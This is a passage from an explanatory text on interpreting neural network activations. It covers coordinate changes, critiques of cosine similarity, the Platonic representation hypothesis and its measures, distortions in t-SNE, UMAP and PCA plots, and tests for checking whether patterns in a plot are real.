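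The objection has some merit because a useful direction often has a part that later layers ignore. We saw this with "cat" and "happy", where the direction that stored each feature differed from the probe that read it. A more informative test is whether the part that later layers do read changes with the label on real inputs. In the example with a and b it doesn't, which we can check by measuring b before making any swap.

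## What do distances, angles and two-dimensional plots show?

Distances and angles between activations can show which inputs a network treats as similar, but they also depend on a coordinate system that could have come out differently in training. Two-dimensional plots add further distortions. Some popular plotting methods can turn barely grouped data into distinct clusters, and PCA can turn a random walk into a smooth arc.

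### The same function in different coordinates

As with a linear autoencoder's code, we can change the coordinates of a layer's activation h without affecting the output if the next layer undoes the change. If the next layer starts by computing Wh, we can multiply every h by an invertible matrix M and replace W with WM⁻¹, because

(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

The distances and angles between activations may still change.

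A shear can change distances and angles substantially. Let M be the shear that turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + h₂, h₂). It leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the angle between the two falls from 90 degrees to 45 and the distance from 1.41 to 1. If the next layer originally computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, it can get the same number from the new coordinates by using the weights w₁ and w₂ − w₁. Both networks then compute the same function, although the two inputs, judged by their angle, look unrelated in the first and fairly similar in the second.

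Some components of a network limit this freedom. With a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, it matters whether a shear comes before or after. Applying ReLU to (−1, 1) and then the shear (x, y) → (x + y, y) gives (1, 1), while applying the shear first gives (0, 1). The only invertible matrices that give the same result before or after ReLU are those that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. The axes of an MLP's hidden units are therefore fixed, but their scales are still free, and changing the scales can change angles.

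No nonlinearity of this kind acts directly on a transformer's residual stream, because the layers read from it and write to it through linear maps. The main restriction there comes from the rescaling step, which divides a vector by its root mean square. A rotation leaves that quantity unchanged and a shear doesn't. In a transformer with this step before every reading, we can rotate or reflect the residual stream, or enlarge it uniformly, and none of these changes affects an angle. (Some models also subtract the average of the coordinates, which restricts the rotations a little further.)

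So angles in the residual stream are less arbitrary than the shear suggests, although they still don't show how a particular layer responds.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Search engines and recommendation systems often use it to measure how alike two things are. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that for some models these scores are arbitrary.

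Some recommendation models give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every film and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, all the predictions stay the same, but the two films move to (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity becomes 0.8. Doing the same to the second coordinate instead gives −0.8.

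The penalty on large weights determines whether training fixes the scale of each coordinate. A penalty on the product of the two learned matrices, which in a linear model has the same effect as randomly dropping inputs, allows any rescaling of the coordinates. If the model has as many dimensions as there are items, one of the equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of zero. A separate penalty on each matrix, similar to ordinary weight decay, fixes the scales and leaves only rotations free, which don't affect cosines.

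Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and trained models with 50 dimensions. Under the first penalty, three reasonable choices of scale gave very different similarities between items. The second penalty gives only one set of similarities, but the researchers leave open whether these are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training a model on dot products and then judging it by cosines. If training keeps every vector at length 1, coordinates can no longer be stretched freely, because stretching them would change the vectors' lengths. Ranking neighbours by distance or by cosine then gives the same order. The reply narrows the criticism more than it refutes it, since Steck and colleagues had already suggested training on cosine similarity.

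A well-defined similarity measure can still be unsuitable for a given purpose. A glowing review and a scathing review of the same restaurant share a subject but express opposite opinions, and no single similarity score can express both facts. A few very large coordinates can also dominate the cosine similarity between raw language-model activations.

### Can each coordinate have its own meaning?

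Researchers have long hoped to train networks with disentangled latent spaces, in which each coordinate controls one factor of the data, such as an object's size or colour. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no amount of unlabelled data can guarantee this on its own.

Rectangles make the problem concrete. Let a be the logarithm of a rectangle's width and b the logarithm of its height, and suppose that both follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

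s = (a + b)/√2 and r = (a − b)/√2

The number s grows with the rectangle's area, and r grows as the rectangle gets wider relative to its height. These two numbers also follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and they describe every rectangle just as exactly. One latent space could use width and height, and another area and proportions. Both would fit the same rectangles perfectly, so the unlabelled pictures give no reason to prefer either.

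The theorem extends this to independent factors of any continuous distribution. We can transform each factor to follow a normal distribution, rotate the transformed factors, and convert each coordinate back. This mixes every factor into every coordinate but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. A decoder can still produce the same outputs by undoing the mixing first.

Labels or further assumptions can determine which axes to use. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, and at most one of these follows a bell curve, independent component analysis can find the right axes. The linear VAE also has particular axes, the principal components, but a direction of high variance needn't correspond to a factor anyone would name.

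### Do separately trained networks share a geometry?

Two networks often arrange the same inputs in somewhat similar ways, even though they could arrange them entirely differently. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared model of reality, even if one learns only from text and another only from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

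They tested it with 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. A vision model computed a vector for each image, and a language model computed one for each caption. For each image-caption pair, they listed the ten nearest neighbours in each model's space and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. The average of these shares is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. More capable language models tended to score higher when compared with the vision model.

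Another common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). We subtract each model's average activation, fill a table with the dot products between every two inputs, and compute the cosine similarity between the two models' tables. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) writes it,

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where K_A and K_B are the centred tables and ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Rotating either space or enlarging it uniformly leaves the score unchanged. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes a remark by Huh and colleagues that CKA showed only "a very weak trend", even between models of the same kind.

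Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wide networks score highly on CKA even if they have nothing in common. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d independent coordinates, the expected score is about

d / (n + d)

With 1,024 items and 4,096 coordinates, the baseline score is 0.8. Real activations spread their variance less evenly, so their baseline is lower, but it still rises with width. Depth also inflates the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and with more layers it is more likely that some pair will match well by chance.

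To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images and recomputed the best match many times. They then measured how far the real score exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, as a fraction of the gap between that percentile and the maximum score of 1. If the percentile is 0.80 and the real score is 0.85, the corrected score is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

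In 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A further test found no agreement on the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

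Neighbours among 1,024 items may not be very close. If the collection contains only a few cars, those cars will be each other's neighbours in both models. With millions of images, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision model can be another car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour of its caption in a language model can be a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with larger collections. With ten neighbours, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million, but it means that more than 99% of the neighbours differed. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

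When Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow to 1% of the collection, the score for images and text stayed stable. The original result used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so they argue that both this result and the part that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction reflect agreement on broad categories. The link with capability was also weaker in newer models. Among 55 language models, the recent ones didn't continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though they partly continued it on measures closer to next-word prediction.

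Short captions can't explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs and compared how models rank the distances between all pairs of items. Longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models until they reached 100 to 250 words. Beyond that length, a vision model and a language model agreed only 51 to 58% as well as two vision models did. Their agreement was highest, at 0.75, when the comparison kept only the three leading components of each space, and it fell to 0.55 as the smaller components were added back.

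Translation between spaces is another kind of evidence. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained networks to convert one text model's embeddings into another's without matching pairs, partly by requiring that translating a vector there and back return the original. Koepke and colleagues also mention a 2026 result in which a single rotation maps between separately trained models that handle both images and text. A rotation preserves angles, so the models' spaces match closely. A flexible translator is weaker evidence of a match, because it can bend one space into another even if the distances in them differ.

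The evidence supports the view that different networks arrange their representations in broadly similar ways, and more so when they are trained on the same kind of data. It doesn't justify assuming that a distance measured in one network means the same thing in another.

### How t-SNE and UMAP make a plot

Activations have thousands of coordinates and a page has two, so researchers often use a nonlinear method to draw them. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the best known, t-SNE, in 2008. It works in four steps:

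1. For each point i, turn distances into probabilities. Point j gets a probability proportional to exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²), where dᵢⱼ is its distance from i, and the probabilities for all the other points add up to 1.
2. Choose σᵢ separately for each point so that it has roughly the same effective number of neighbours as every other point. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. Then average the probabilities in both directions and rescale them, which gives pᵢⱼ for each pair.
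3. Place all the points on the page and give each pair a similarity proportional to 1/(1 + D²), where D is their distance on the page. Scale these so that they add up to 1 and call them qᵢⱼ.
4. Move the points to reduce the sum of pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ) over all pairs.

The last step of t-SNE pulls neighbours together and pushes all pairs apart. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) explains that programs usually multiply the pull by a constant, often 12, for the first part of the run, which draws clusters together. The final layout depends on where the points start, because the procedure can stop at any arrangement that small moves don't improve.

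UMAP, which Leland McInnes and colleagues introduced in 2018, also balances attraction and repulsion. It links each point to its k nearest neighbours, and the strength of the link from i to j is

exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a link of strength 1, however far away it is. UMAP sets σᵢ so that the strengths add up to a fixed total for every point, then combines two links of strengths a and b between the same pair into a + b − ab. On the page, a pair's similarity falls with distance from 1 towards 0. The loss, a cross-entropy, penalises strong links between distant points and missing links between close ones. In practice, the program pulls linked pairs together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart.

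### False sizes and false gaps

Both methods adapt to the local scale, so they lose most of the information about density. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another, t-SNE uses values of σ ten times as large for it and gets the same probabilities. Two clusters with equal numbers of points can therefore appear the same size in the plot, even though one is far more spread out. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable, because once two clusters are so far apart that the probabilities between them are almost zero, moving them ten times further apart hardly changes the loss.

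Adding the same constant to all the squared distances between data points doesn't change a t-SNE plot. Adding C multiplies every term for point i by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this to prove that you can't tell from a t-SNE plot how strong the clusters in the data are.

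Suppose points in the same cluster are all 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart. We then add one new coordinate for each point, which is √50 for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. The squared distances rise from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. Points in different clusters are now only 1.5% further apart than points in the same cluster, but the set of possible t-SNE plots is unchanged.

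Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, which is a point's average distance to the nearest other cluster minus its average distance to its own cluster, divided by the larger of the two. In this example, the score falls from 0.5 to about 0.015. They built a similar impostor for a real data set of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor kept the order of the distances and had much weaker clusters, but its plot was almost impossible to tell apart from the plot of the real data. UMAP moved the clusters around but also gave much the same picture.

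Adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't affect t-SNE, and independent noise in many dimensions does roughly that. t-SNE can therefore reveal groups that the noise would otherwise hide, such as the real but faint groups in the example. But when points are nearly equidistant, the plot depends on tiny differences in distance. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points with almost equal squared distances and produced completely different plots by changing those squared distances by no more than about 1%.

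A single extra point can also make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. They then added a point at the overall average. In so many dimensions, the points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from their cluster's centre, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. The two clusters vanished from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but several could distort its clusters too.

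t-SNE can also hide outliers. However remote a point is, step 1 gives it neighbours whose probabilities add up to 1, so t-SNE has to place it near other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA mostly kept them apart.

### What theory allows

Bergam and colleagues cite proofs from 2018 and 2019 that t-SNE shows round, well-separated clusters in the data as separate clusters in the plot. However, separate clusters in a plot don't prove that the data has well-separated clusters.

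Li and Mossel examine what happens when all the points are the same distance apart. The probabilities pᵢⱼ are then all equal, and the loss is lowest when the similarities in the plot are equal too. At most three distinct points in a plane can be equally far from one another, so with four or more the best solution puts every point in the same place. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly equidistant, and Li and Mossel prove that, under certain conditions on the number of points, the best plot squeezes almost all of them into a tiny region. Real plots don't usually look like this, possibly because the program stops at an arrangement that doesn't minimise the loss. If so, a good-looking plot depends more on how the program searches than on the loss t-SNE is supposed to minimise.

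*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) shows that, for many data sets, no method can map the points into a fixed small number of dimensions while keeping all neighbours close and all other points further away. For example, a point might have six neighbours that aren't neighbours of each other. If all six lie within 1 centimetre of it on a flat page, at least two of them are within 1 centimetre of each other, because six directions from a point can't all be more than 60 degrees apart. In a high-dimensional space, a point can have thousands of such neighbours. A general word like "music" might be close to many specialised terms that have little to do with each other.

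Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP plots to sort cells by type, and have argued for some time about how far to trust the plots. According to Bergam and colleagues, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter (2023) found that such plots of single-cell data were highly distorted and often misrepresented both neighbourhoods and clusters, and concluded that they are unreliable for exploring data. Others defend the plots as a source of ideas to test by other means, which seems reasonable if the tests are carried out.

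### Arcs and loops in PCA plots

A PCA plot is easier to interpret because it is a projection, which never increases the distance between points. Two points that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full space, so PCA can't create a gap, although it may hide one. It can also make points appear to form a path that doesn't exist in the full space.

Imagine a point that takes 1,000 steps in random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions. It has no destination and never deliberately turns. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018), Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein show that its position along the kth principal component after t of n steps is nonetheless proportional to

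cos(πkt/n)

The steps of a random walk in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two moments in the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. The matrix of similarities between moments therefore has a fixed, regular pattern, and its eigenvectors are cosine waves. The months of the year form a ring in word embeddings for a related reason.

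If x is the first component and y the second, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, the identity cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 gives

y = 2x² − 1

which is a parabola. The plot shows a clean arc. Plotting the second component against the third gives a curve that crosses itself and forms a loop. The components also look important, because the kth one holds a share of about 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first and 15% for the second, so an arc can account for three quarters of the variance of a walk without any plan.

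The arc correctly reflects that nearby moments are similar, but its bend is not evidence of a turning point or a cycle. The second component has the same value at the start and end of the walk, as if the walk had partly returned, even though those two moments are the furthest apart. Activations that change gradually along a text, or from layer to layer, could produce similar curves even if the network doesn't use the curves in its computation.

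### Checking a helix in nuclear physics

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) had to deal with this problem in *From Neurons to Neutrons*. They trained small networks on data from 3,363 atomic nuclei to predict the properties of a nucleus from its numbers of protons and neutrons. Each number had its own learned embedding, and the first three principal components of these embeddings arranged the numbers along a helix. The problem is that PCA tends to produce waves at several frequencies from any smoothly varying data.

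One check was to keep only the leading components and run the rest of the network on them. A few components recovered most of the network's accuracy, so those directions mattered to its predictions. Another check was to look for details that random walks don't produce. One component separated even numbers from odd ones, which makes physical sense because protons and neutrons gain stability by forming pairs.

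In the most informative check, Kitouni and colleagues fitted a formula to the helix, altered the formula's parameters one at a time and fed the new positions back into the network. Lengthening the helix raised the predicted binding energy (the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart) per particle by a roughly constant amount. Widening it sharpened the peak around the most stable nuclei, and doubling its frequency produced two peaks instead of one. The network's predictions therefore depend on position along and around the helix, which an artefact of PCA wouldn't explain.

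The helix appeared only when binding energy was among the quantities the network had to predict, and it also depended on weight decay. A network trained without weight decay arranged the numbers along a continuous curve that was not a helix, and its accuracy on new nuclei was somewhat comparable. So the helix is one of several usable arrangements, and weight decay favours it.

Kitouni and colleagues chose the part of the plot that looked most like a helix before fitting the formula, and they didn't report the same plots for shuffled data or an untrained network. The interventions largely make up for these weaknesses, because altering a pattern chosen by eye would be unlikely to change the output in such regular ways if the network didn't use it.

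### Four tests for any plot

Shuffling labels is the easiest way to test whether a pattern in a plot is real. If a plot seems to group activations by topic, we can reassign the topic labels at random, measure the grouping again and repeat this 200 times. If no shuffled version groups as strongly as the real one, the chance of such a result without any real connection is at most 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Gröger and colleagues warn that shuffling assumes the items are interchangeable. Tokens from one document aren't interchangeable with tokens from another, so we should shuffle labels between whole documents.

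The shuffle also has to destroy the pattern being tested and preserve everything else. Shuffling the order of the points in a random walk would make the arc look meaningful, because the real order follows the curve and a shuffled one doesn't. A better comparison reverses the direction of randomly chosen steps, which gives another walk with steps of the same length. If the new walk has the same arc, a random walk is enough to explain it.

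Running the same inputs through the same architecture with random weights, then plotting the results again, helps separate what training added from what was already in the data. Night and day photographs would probably still form separate groups, because their pixels differ so much and random layers preserve much of that difference. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* makes a similar point about comparing models, whose activations depend on the inputs as well as the network.

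If we used the labels to choose the view, we must check it on held-out points. With 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, we can nearly always find a direction that separates any two groups perfectly, even if we assigned the groups by coin flips. The separation between coin-flip groups disappears when we project new activations onto the same direction. The map from language models to the night sky passed a test on held-out points. Standard t-SNE has no rule for placing new points, so we have to check its clusters by other means, such as measuring distances in the full space or repeating the plot with different samples, starting positions and perplexities.

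An intervention tests whether the network uses a pattern in the plot. We move an activation from one cluster to another, or further along a curve, and check whether the output changes as we predicted. It helps to compare the result with that of an equally large move in a random direction. We should also test positions between the points, because these regions can be empty, as they seem to be in the weekday ring.
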